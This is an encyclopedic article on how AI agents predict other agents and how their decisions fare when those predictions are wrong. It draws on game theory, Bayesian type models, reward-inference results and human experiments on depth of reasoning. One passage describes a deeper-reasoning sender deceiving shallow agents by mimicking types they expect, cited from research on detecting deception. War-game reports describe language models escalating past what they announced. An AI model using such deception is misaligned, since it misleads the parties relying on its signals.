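# Robustness of AI decisions to mistaken models of other agents' intentions

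## Models of other agents and the decisions they drive

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, such as driving a car or haggling over a price. When people or other agents share its surroundings, the results of its actions depend partly on theirs, so it has to predict what they will do. Its *model* of another agent is whatever it uses to make that prediction, including any assumptions about the other's goals, reasoning and errors. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define such a model as a function that takes some of the interaction history and returns a prediction, often of the other agent's next action. Research on robustness to mistaken models examines how an agent should choose when that prediction may be wrong. Most of its tools come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on several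 parties.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 war games. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, wrote down a forecast of its rival's next move, and then chose its own move without seeing the rival's choice. Payne scored the moves on an escalation ladder that ends at 1,000, which represents full strategic nuclear war. In games without a deadline, the forecasts were fairly good. Claude's were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

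Some forecasts of rivals' moves failed badly under deadlines. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and sometimes threatened more than it carried out. On the last turn, Gemini cited that record and forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. The simulation, which sometimes replaces a chosen move with a harsher one to imitate accidents, then raised this one to the top of the escalation ladder. Even before that change, the forecast had missed the shift from conventional to nuclear weapons. Twenty-one games are few, and Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so it is hard to say how much of the failure comes from time pressure. In this game, though, the forecast clearly failed because Gemini reasonably relied on GPT-5.2's past behaviour, which then changed.

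### Games, equilibria and guarantees

In game theory, a *game* consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the *payoffs*, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. A *strategy* is a rule that specifies a player's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation of the game. The *best response* to a prediction of how the others will play is the strategy with the highest average payoff if the prediction is correct.

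Two agents must decide, at the same time and without communicating, whether to join a common project. If both join, each gets 4. An agent that joins alone gets 0, and an agent that stays out gets 3 whatever the other does. Each cell in the table gives agent A's payoff, then agent B's.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A stays out** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both agents join, neither gains by switching alone, since staying out would reduce its payoff from 4 to 3. Both joining is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Both staying out is also a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switched to joining would be alone and get 0 instead of 3. In a third equilibrium, each agent joins with probability exactly 3/4, which leaves the other indifferent, but the slightest shift in either agent's prediction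 upsets it. Game theorists call games with this structure stag hunts, after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare alone.

An agent can also choose without predicting what its partner will do, by comparing the payoff each strategy guarantees. Joining guarantees 0 and staying out guarantees 3. Tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees an average payoff of 1.5, which is what the agent gets if the partner stays out. Staying out is therefore the *maximin strategy*, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff.

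So the payoffs alone do not settle what to do, because the agent must give up its guaranteed 3 to reach the better equilibrium. If it expects its partner to join with probability *p*, joining yields 4*p* on average, which exceeds 3 only when *p* is above three quarters. The decision therefore depends on the agent's model of its partner, which supplies *p*.

Predicting the other player matters far less in some games. A *zero-sum game* is one in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each of the three moves at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium strategy is also a maximin strategy, so an agent can play an equilibrium strategy and keep its guarantee without modeling the opponent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks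 from Advanced AI* that this lets designers build strong competitors without considering who the opponents will be, but that it no longer works once the players' interests overlap. For example, an agent that plays its half of "both join" has no guarantee beyond 0.

A model of the other player can be useful even in zero-sum games. Early chess programs optimised their moves against a flawless opponent. Albrecht and Stone recount that researchers later recognised that real players have limitations, and that a program could do better by knowing them. In such games, a model can help an agent win more than it could guarantee without one (the later discussion of exploitability covers how to do this safely). In the joint-project game, an agent without a model has no sound reason to try for the payoff of 4.

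Most dealings between real parties are *mixed-motive*, meaning that their interests partly coincide and partly clash. Bargaining is the standard case, since a buyer and a seller may both want the sale, but the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. In parallel runs of the market, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when the larger Claude Opus 4.5 did the selling and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Anthropic measured prices but not the agents' forecasts, so the gap may reflect bargaining skill as much as a better reading of the buyer. More troublingly, the people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. In a survey afterwards, on a seven-point scale with 4 as perfectly fair,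 participants rated the deals Opus had struck 4.05 and those Haiku had struck 4.06.

### From types to a prediction

An agent often has too few observations of a partner to model it from behaviour alone, so a common shortcut is to start from a list of *types*. A type is a hypothesis about the other agent, complete enough to give a probability for each action that agent might take next. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types into game theory in the 1960s, for situations such as arms control talks in which neither side knows the other's aims or strength. In AI, a designer may write the types by hand, or a program may learn them from earlier partners.

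A system must judge that something is an agent before it models that agent's intentions, and it has little reason to predict the decisions of something it has classified as an object. In December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi in Los Angeles hit a sidewalk delivery robot at about 4 miles per hour. Waymo's spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) that the car had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object, and that its software drives more cautiously around pedestrians and children. A human was supervising the robot remotely at the time. It is unclear whether the classification made any difference, since the robot rolled into the turning lane just as the car arrived and the car braked hard.

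The agent first assigns each type a *prior*, the probability it gives that type before seeing any behaviour. Each time the other agent acts, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, raising them for types under which the action was likely and lowering them for the rest. It then averages the types' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities, and plays a best response to the averaged prediction.

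The joint-project game shows the steps at work. Let the agent consider two types of partner: a *joiner*, who joins 90% of the time, and a *loner*, who joins 20% of the time. It starts with even odds. Its prediction is then

*p* = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55,

so joining would pay 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 on average and the agent stays out. Next it watches the partner join a similar project with somebody else. Bayes' rule gives

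P(joiner | joined) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

The new prediction is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77. Joining now has an expected payoff of about 3.09, slightly more than 3, so this one observation changes the best response from staying out to joining. If the agent had started with a 30% belief that the other agent was a joiner, the same observation would have raised its prediction only to about 0.66, and it would still have stayed out. Albrecht and Stone report experiments in which the choice of prior had a significant long-term effect on payoffs.

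When two agents of this kind meet, each with even priors over only these two types, each expects 2.2 from joining and stays out. Each then sees the other stay out, and its belief that the other is a joiner drops from 1/2 to 1/9. After a second round that belief is 1/65, so both agents are 98% sure that they face a loner. Both are wrong, because either would have joined if it had expected the other to join, and neither type describes an agent like that. A model whose set of possibilities leaves out the truth is *misspecified*, and more data cannot correct it.

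Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such learning works if players' beliefs give some probability to every event that has a real chance of happening. Players who then update by Bayes' rule and best respond will eventually predict each other's future play as accurately as one likes. The two wary agents don't meet this condition. Each faces a partner who will never join, but endless refusal has probability zero under both types on its list, since even a loner joins one time in five. So each agent keeps expecting a 20% chance that its partner will join.

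In practice, an approximate model of other agents may be good enough. Albrecht and Stone describe experiments by Barrett and colleagues in a simulated pursuit game, where an agent could do well even though none of its types matched its partners, as long as some were close. Adding types can produce a closer match, but the agent must compute every type's predictions at every step. For this reason, *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) recommends keeping the number of types small.

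### Four things to get wrong

A model of another agent can be mistaken about that agent's goals. For example, the owner of a flat may turn away a real offer because they think a visitor is a keen buyer, when the visitor only wants to see how the neighbours live. AI agents also make this mistake about their own users. In the Anthropic market, one agent, working from an interview of under ten minutes, bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but he had no use for a second one.

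A model of another agent can also be wrong about *depth of reasoning*, the number of rounds of "what will they do, given what they expect of me" that the agent works through. Economists grade this kind of reasoning with level-k models. A driver underestimates other people's depth when he leaves the motorway to avoid holiday traffic, without considering that they might do the same, and finds the side road full. Another driver overestimates it when she stays in the jam because she expects the clever drivers to have left, and hardly anybody has. Gemini's failed forecast in the war game may be an error of this kind. Gemini took GPT-5.2's restraint for a habit, but on Payne's reading GPT-5.2 was using its own reputation.

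An agent may also fail to act as it intends. A friend may want to come to dinner, understand the plan and still turn up on the wrong evening. An agent that assumes its partners always do the same thing in the same situation can plan more easily, but it rules out slips and, as Albrecht and Stone note, deliberate randomness. In a second deadline game, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the war game's accident rule turned into a full strategic strike. Payne counts this among Gemini's dramatic failures, but the forecast was close to what GPT-5.2 had decided.

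An opponent can mistake a deliberate strategy for an error. Once a crisis turned nuclear, Claude escalated further than it had announced in well over half of its moves. In a game it lost decisively, GPT-5.2 attributed this pattern to poor self-calibration, judging that Claude could not control its own escalation. Payne considers the pattern a deliberate strategy, and Claude's written reasoning supports that.

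The last kind of mistake concerns shared conventions, and agents can make it even when they are right about everything else. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side, though they want the same thing, because they lack a common rule for who goes where. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case with language models directing cars. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as in the United States, and another to pull to the left, following Indian practice. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), against 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The result shows that a common goal helps little when conventions conflict. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the failure rate doesn't indicate how often conventions conflict on real roads.

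Something similar happened on a real road in October 2026, when robotaxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla blocked one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the person who filmed it said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Tesla tried reversing to make room, and that the cars remained stuck after repeated maneuvers. Human drivers settle such standoffs with a glance or a wave, but the three cars had no shared way to communicate. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) adds that their makers had trained them to cope with human drivers, who are erratic in a different way from other robotaxis. A video cannot show what each car predicted, so it is a guess, though a natural one, that the cars misjudged one another's intentions.

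Any of the four mistakes can make an agent too willing or too reluctant to cooperate. An agent that expects too much of its partner joins the project alone and gets 0. This is usually called being *exploited*, although in the joint-project game the partner gains nothing by it and may have meant no harm. An agent that expects too little is *overcautious*. It stays out and gives up a gain to guard against behaviour that the partner would not have shown. An agent that joins alone discovers its mistake at once, but two agents that stay out because each distrusts the other get 3 each, round after round, without seeing any evidence that they were wrong.

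## Identifying how a model of another agent can be wrong

An agent can correct some, but not all, of its mistakes about a partner by watching it for longer. Two explanations may fit everything the partner could do equally well, or the agent may not have considered the true explanation. The agent's own choices can also prevent it from seeing the behavior that would reveal its mistake.

### Goals and errors look alike

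Few agents always take their best action, so methods for inferring goals from behaviour usually assume *quantal response*: better actions are more likely, but none is certain. In the most common version, logit choice, the odds between two actions *a* and *b* follow

log [P(*a*) / P(*b*)] = precision × (payoff of *a* − payoff of *b*),

where a high precision means few errors. Suppose a partner joins projects 88% of the time, which corresponds to a log-odds of 2. A partner with precision 2 who values joining by 1 more than staying out would behave this way. So would a more careless partner with precision 1 who values joining by 2 more. Further observations of the same choice measure the 88% more exactly, but they cannot separate the two partners, because only the product shows in behaviour.

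Changing the payoffs can reveal the difference between the two partners. If the agent offers 1 for staying out, the first partner becomes indifferent and joins half the time, while the second still prefers joining by 1 and joins 73% of the time. One such offer is enough to tell them apart, provided the agent knows what the payment is worth to the partner. Doubling every payoff would not help, because it would double both products and leave the partners equally likely to join. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, similarly warns that rescaled rewards with a matching noise scale can produce identical behaviour in travellers.

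A wrong precision does limited damage. It scales every inferred payoff by the same factor, so the order of preferences stays the same however large the error (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). An agent can therefore know what its partner prefers without knowing how much it would take to change the partner's mind. This holds only if the same precision applies to all choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets attention vary from one comparison to the next and allows for defaults, which are options that people lean towards whatever the rewards. Any set of rewards then fits any set of comparisons, so collecting more comparisons does not help identify the rewards.

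An agent can similarly confuse a partner's beliefs with its preferences. A partner that stays out may dislike the project or may expect to be alone in it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this problem for people who make a series of choices over time. Many reward functions produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour once the environment changes. Outside knowledge can help determine which explanation is right. For example, a tennis server presumably wants to win the game, and with that goal fixed, Anderson and colleagues could infer what professional servers believe about their own serves. Watching the same agent in two environments that work differently enough can also identify its rewards, up to a constant. In a game, though, the partner's environment includes the agent's own strategy. *Learning Rewards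 in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that a single fixed pair of strategies can leave the rewards undetermined, so an agent that never varies its play may never learn what its partner wants.

These remedies assume that the observer already knows, at least roughly, how the partner turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, any rule that turns rewards into actions, and show that any reward function can produce any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose, and watching the player in more games, or in other kinds of game, does not reveal which.

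Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is not enough to identify its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. For example, the agent may want nothing and just happen to act as it does, or it may want exactly the actions it takes. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the agent pursues the opposite goals with the opposite planner, adds only a few symbols to the program, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less rigorously, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because human biases take so much detail to describe.

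Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake.

The result matters less to an agent that only has to predict behaviour. In the proof, the observer already knows what the person does in every situation, so all the explanations predict equally well. Real agents, however, see only part of a partner's behaviour and use the inferred goals to guess the rest, and some have to act on the partner's behalf. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) similarly says that the wrong goals can be good enough for a machine that imitates somebody, but not for one that is supposed to find out what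 that person wants.

### How far small errors spread

No model of human behaviour is exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct one yields nearly correct goals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it may not. When actions vary continuously, as with steering or throttle, then for any data and any assumed model there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose goals the observer gets badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing the modelled behaviour at exactly the actions in the data and almost nowhere else. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a person unlikely.

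Hong and colleagues' second, more encouraging result is that the average error in the inferred goals is at most proportional to the error in the human model, as long as both the real and the assumed behaviour are *strongly log-concave* in the goals. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch back to vanilla. The condition fails even in a simple navigation task they describe.

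The researchers then tested the bound in small grid worlds, where simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about the near future. They also tested it in a game about landing a spacecraft, where ten real people tended to crash because they did not allow for gravity. In each case, the error in the inferred goals shrank as the model came closer to the actual behaviour. However, the conditions were favourable. Each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. For the real players, the researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of a policy copied from the players, but a designer trying to improve a model has no such direct way to bring it closer to the true behaviour.

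Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion because they require a guarantee that covers every possible set of goals. They measure error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all strategies alike, to 1. If the observer's estimate of the person's discount rate (how much less a reward counts when it comes later) is wrong by any amount, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they regard as very large. The same holds if the observer is wrong about how actions change the world.

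Suppose we add a huge loss now and a huge gain later to a person's real goals, sized to cancel exactly at that person's discount rate. The person's behaviour stays the same. At a slightly different rate the two terms no longer quite cancel, and because they are huge, the remainder outweighs the real goals. Few people have goals like that, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such goals in advance might make it possible to infer goals from behaviour despite the error, if the true goals are not ruled out too.

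Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions with tiny values can be numerically close and still rank every option in opposite orders. The objection is fair, but the two groups mostly answer different questions. Hong and colleagues show that inference can degrade gradually when the observer already knows most of what the person wants. Skalse and Abate show that this is not guaranteed when the observer knows very little.

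The kind of error also matters. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that wrongly treating people as noisily rational hurt reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a simulated person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward instead of a distant one. An observer who assumes normal foresight concludes that the distant reward cannot be worth much more, but the person never saw it.

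### The ceiling on depth

A model can also leave out partners who reason further than the agent does. In models with levels, a level-0 agent does not reason about others, a level-1 agent responds to level 0, and so on. An agent at level *k* therefore considers only types below *k*. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among those types, so no evidence can lead the agent to believe in a type at level *k* or higher.

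An agent that reasons at level *k* cannot simply add a level to model a partner at level *k* + 1. That partner predicts an agent at level *k*, so a model of the partner would have to contain a model of the agent itself. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) attributes the limit to this self-reference. According to the paper, the limit also leaves shallow agents open to manipulation, because a deeper partner can work out which shallow type its own behaviour will resemble. A deceptive sender does this in the paper's ultimatum game, which is discussed later with the detection of failed models.

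The ceiling limits what an agent can explain, but the agent can still notice that its partner's behaviour is improbable under every type on its list, even if it has no idea why. It can also predict behaviour that it can't explain. If a deep reasoner joins nine times in ten, an agent that only counts how often its partner joins will predict this rate correctly for as long as the partner maintains it. The ceiling exists only because each level builds on the one below, so a model without levels could avoid it.

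### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem from the previous section shows what a model without levels would need. When two players repeat a known game forever, it is enough that each gives the other's actual strategy a positive probability, however small. Their beliefs then contain a *grain of truth*, and the players come to forecast each other accurately and approach a Nash equilibrium to within any chosen margin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the guarantee on forecasts also holds when the other player is learning.

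It is hard to ensure that both players give some probability to the other's real strategy. Each player's real strategy is a best response to its beliefs, so if both players' beliefs cover the same list of strategies, that list must contain the best responses to those beliefs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that adding one strategy can break this property in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always gives a player a better result in a single round, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the list contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round *t*, or until the other defects, then defect forever", the best response to any beliefs over the list is also on it. This is no longer true once tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added.

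John Nachbar proved in 1997 that in many repeated games, if both players can learn to predict a suitably rich and similar range of strategies, their best responses fall outside that range. As a simple illustration, if two rock-paper-scissors players who never randomise both learned to predict each other perfectly, both would win every round, which is impossible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that when players are unsure of each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players in some games cannot learn to predict one another by any method, because each player's reactions to the other make the other's forecasts wrong.

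Leike and colleagues solved this problem with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program consults the device. For example, a program might ask which of two outputs it is more likely to give and then give the other one. Any definite answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random with equal odds. The program then gives each output half the time, and neither answer is wrong. With such an oracle, players can reason about each other without a hierarchy of levels. The resulting set of strategies includes every strategy a computer can carry out and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about which of these strategies the other players use.

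Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, judge that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because its convergence result needed players who sometimes act on a randomly chosen hypothesis. The new paper, which shares two of the 2016 paper's three authors, supplies the missing proof for players who always best respond. These results don't yet give designers a usable program, because a computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely but can't determine how close the approximation is.

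Even a perfect grain of truth does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that agents with a grain of truth need not end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since constant defection is also an equilibrium. In the joint-project game, both agents staying out is an equilibrium too.

### Beliefs that play never tests

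An agent can predict another agent's every move correctly and still be seriously wrong about its intentions. Suppose two agents play the joint-project game repeatedly, and each is willing to join in every later round once it has seen the other join. Each thinks its partner is probably a refuser, who will never join, but gives probability *q* to the truth. Both stay out. Refusers and willing partners both stay out until somebody joins, so what each agent sees is equally likely under either hypothesis, and *q* never changes. Each agent has considered the true hypothesis and predicts every move correctly, but neither learns that the other is willing.

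An agent could find out by joining once and then staying out for a round to see whether its partner follows. The test costs 3, the payoff it gives up in the first round. If the partner is willing, the agent gains 1 in every round after the second. With *N* rounds left, the test pays on average only if

*q* × (*N* − 2) > 3.

With 12 rounds left, the experiment is justified only if *q* exceeds 0.3. An agent that starts with *q* at 0.1 would need more than 32 rounds to justify it, so in a shorter game it rationally stays out to the end.

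In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a term Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, each player best responds to its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts them. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but the reverse does not hold, because a Nash equilibrium requires each player to be right about the others' strategies.

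In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016, each player best responds to whichever of its models comes closest to the behaviour it sees, even if its list leaves out the truth. The two wary agents from the previous section, who considered only joiners and loners, end up in such an equilibrium. Each sees its partner stay out every time. The standard measure of mismatch (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 for the loner, who stays out 80% of the time, and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 for the joiner, so each comes to believe its partner is a loner. Joining yields only 0.8 on average against a loner, so both agents stay out and go on producing the same evidence. A test could correct the two agents who had the truth on their lists, but the wary agents would also need a new type on theirs.

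Caution makes false beliefs last longer. Leike and colleagues note that when one wrong move can do permanent damage, a Bayesian agent in an unknown environment may avoid the risky action forever and so never correct the prior that made it look risky. Their agents avoid this problem by using *Thompson sampling*, which means picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acting for a while as if it were true. With *q* at 0.1, such an agent would treat its partner as willing about one time in ten, and would soon learn the truth. But these random tests are most dangerous where the caution was justified.

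### Failing against a fixed opponent

*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that a leading method, Bayesian Best Response, can fail even when the opponent never learns or changes. The method draws a small sample of possible strategies before play and uses them as its set of opponent types. In one example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock 80% of the time, but no sampled strategy plays it more than half the time. No average of the samples can therefore reach 80%, however long the match lasts.

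The method can miss the truth even when the truth is an average of the samples. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays each move a third of the time. The samples, as probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which average to the correct probabilities. But Bayes' rule concentrates probability on the single sample that fits best, and the first fits slightly better than the third. After 300 typical rounds, the first is about 600 times as probable as the third. The agent then plays scissors every time and expects to gain 0.2 per round, but it gains nothing on average and has become completely predictable.

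Ganzfried's own method searches the whole space of strategies for the most probable one, so it isn't limited by a poor sample. He proves that its model converges to the opponent's true strategy if that strategy stays fixed and the agent keeps playing a set of strategies whose combined results would distinguish any two opponent strategies. The share of games in which the agent plays each strategy in the set must not shrink to zero. An agent that always plays its best response may not play all the strategies it needs to. In poker, for example, an agent that always bets never sees what its opponent does after a check.

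Ganzfried tested the methods on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against 100 randomly drawn opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end, his method won an average of 0.573 per hand, compared with 0.557 for Bayesian Best Response and 0.576 for an ideal player who knew each opponent's strategy. The best equilibrium strategy, which doesn't model the opponent, won only 0.173. Although its model never converged, Bayesian Best Response lost about 3% of the possible winnings and did far better than the equilibrium strategy. It had only ten samples, but the game is tiny and the opponents came from the same distribution as the samples. In a larger game, ten samples are much less likely to include one close to the opponent's true strategy.

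## Estimating how deeply people reason

When the other agents are people, a designer can take the list of types from experiments instead of guessing. Since the 1990s, economists have measured how deeply people reason in games that are new to them. In the best-known of these, the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize.

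No guess above 66.7 makes sense, because two thirds of the average cannot be higher than that. If all the players see this, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, and repeating the argument eventually eliminates everything except 0. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for all players to guess 0. Real players stop much earlier, and two closely related models describe where they stop.

### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

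Modellers usually assume that level-0 players, who do not reason about others, choose at random, so their guesses average 50. In the level-k model, each higher level believes that everybody else is exactly one level below it and best responds. If *s*(*k*) is the guess at level *k*, then

*s*(*k*) = 2/3 × *s*(*k* − 1), with *s*(0) = 50,

which gives 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for levels 0 to 3. (The formula ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.)

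A level-3 player in this model believes that nobody is at level 0 or 1, which is a strange thing for a careful reasoner to believe. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player take all the lower levels into account. They assume that the share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution,

*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) × τ^*k* / *k*!,

where τ is the average number of steps in the population. A level-*k* player knows the relative sizes of the groups below, ignores everybody at level *k* or higher, and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

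*g*(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)], for every level *h* below *k*.

If τ is 1.5, level 0 makes up 22% of the players and level 1 makes up 33%, so a level-2 player gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. This player expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7.

| Level | Share when τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
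| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The level-k guesses keep falling towards 0, while the hierarchy's guesses level off just above 22 because its deep reasoners account for the many shallow players. The average guess in this population is 33.5, so the winning number is 22.3. A level-4 player in the hierarchy almost hits it, while a level-4 player in the level-k model guesses 9.9 and misses by more than 12 after just as much reasoning.

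### What players did in the experiments

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13). First-round guesses averaged 36.7, so the winning number was about 24.5. Nobody guessed 0, and a player who had would have lost to anyone who guessed between 1 and 48. The equilibrium guess of 0 wins only if the other players also reason nearly all the way to 0.

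Other groups in the experiment aimed for half of the average or four thirds of it. In each version the guesses clustered near the predictions for levels 1 and 2, and the clusters moved when the multiplier changed. Clearly, many players were calculating something. Almost half of the players in the half and two-thirds versions were close to level 1 or 2. Only 6% to 10% reached level 3 or higher.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. In the two-thirds groups, the median guess fell from around 30 to between 3 and 10. Nagel found that the most common guess stayed about two steps below the previous round's average, so people were repeating the same short calculation from a lower starting point. An agent that mistook the falling guesses for deeper reasoning, and raised its estimate of people's depth after every round, would have guessed too low.

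Researchers cannot tell from a single guess how a player arrived at it. Suppose a player rules out everything above 66.7 and treats the remaining numbers as equally likely. That player expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2, the same as a level-2 player who never ruled anything out. Researchers therefore began giving each person a series of different games.

In 1995 Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson published choices from 12 small matrix games, in which players pick a row or column of a payoff table. They almost completely rejected level 2 in favour of a "worldly" type, which best responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) suspect this was a mistake, because different ways of reasoning often lead to the same choice when each game has only a few actions.

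Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed 16 two-person games to distinguish these ways of reasoning. Each player had a personal range of guesses and earned more the closer their guess came to a personal multiple of their partner's guess. Suppose both ranges run from 100 to 500, your multiple is 0.7 and your partner's is 1.5. At level 1, you expect your partner to guess 300, so you guess 210. At level 2, you expect a level-1 partner to guess 450, so you guess 315. The equilibrium guess is 350. Players received no feedback between games, and the pattern of a player's guesses across all 16 can help identify how they reason.

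Of 88 players, 43 made exactly the guesses of one type in at least seven games. Twenty of them matched level 1, 12 matched level 2, 3 matched level 3 and 8 matched equilibrium. Each guess could take hundreds of values, so this many exact matches are very unlikely to have occurred by chance. The other 45 players were harder to classify. A statistical analysis of all 88 assigned some of them to a type, but no type reliably described 30 players.

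In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) instead made the reasoning as easy as they could. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels. Asking for 20 is the obvious starting point, 19 is the best response to it, 18 is the best response to 19, and so on. The table compares the choices of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv with the equilibrium, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities.

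| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Students | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |

About three quarters of the students chose 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to levels 3, 2 and 1. Most of those students described this kind of reasoning when Arad and Rubinstein later asked them to explain their choices. Hardly anyone described a fourth step, although it would have required only one more subtraction. A player who knew roughly how deeply these students reasoned could have asked for 17 and earned 23 shekels on average, compared with about 20.3 from the equilibrium mixture.

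Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, found deeper reasoning with *ring games*, in which each of four players has a payoff that depends on their own action and the next player's. The fourth player has one action that is best whatever anyone else does. The third player can work out what to do by assuming that the fourth is rational. The second must also assume that the third makes this assumption, and the first needs one more step. According to the paper's supplement, each person played eight games, one in each position of two rings that differed only in the fourth player's payoffs. People who changed their action between the two rings when they were further from the fourth player had therefore followed a longer chain of reasoning.

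In Kneeland's data, 93% of people were rational themselves and 71% also believed that others were. The share fell to 44% with one more layer of belief and to 22% with another. More people completed long chains of reasoning than in the guessing game. The ring game may make it easier to see where to begin because one player's choice is obvious.

### How much the average varies

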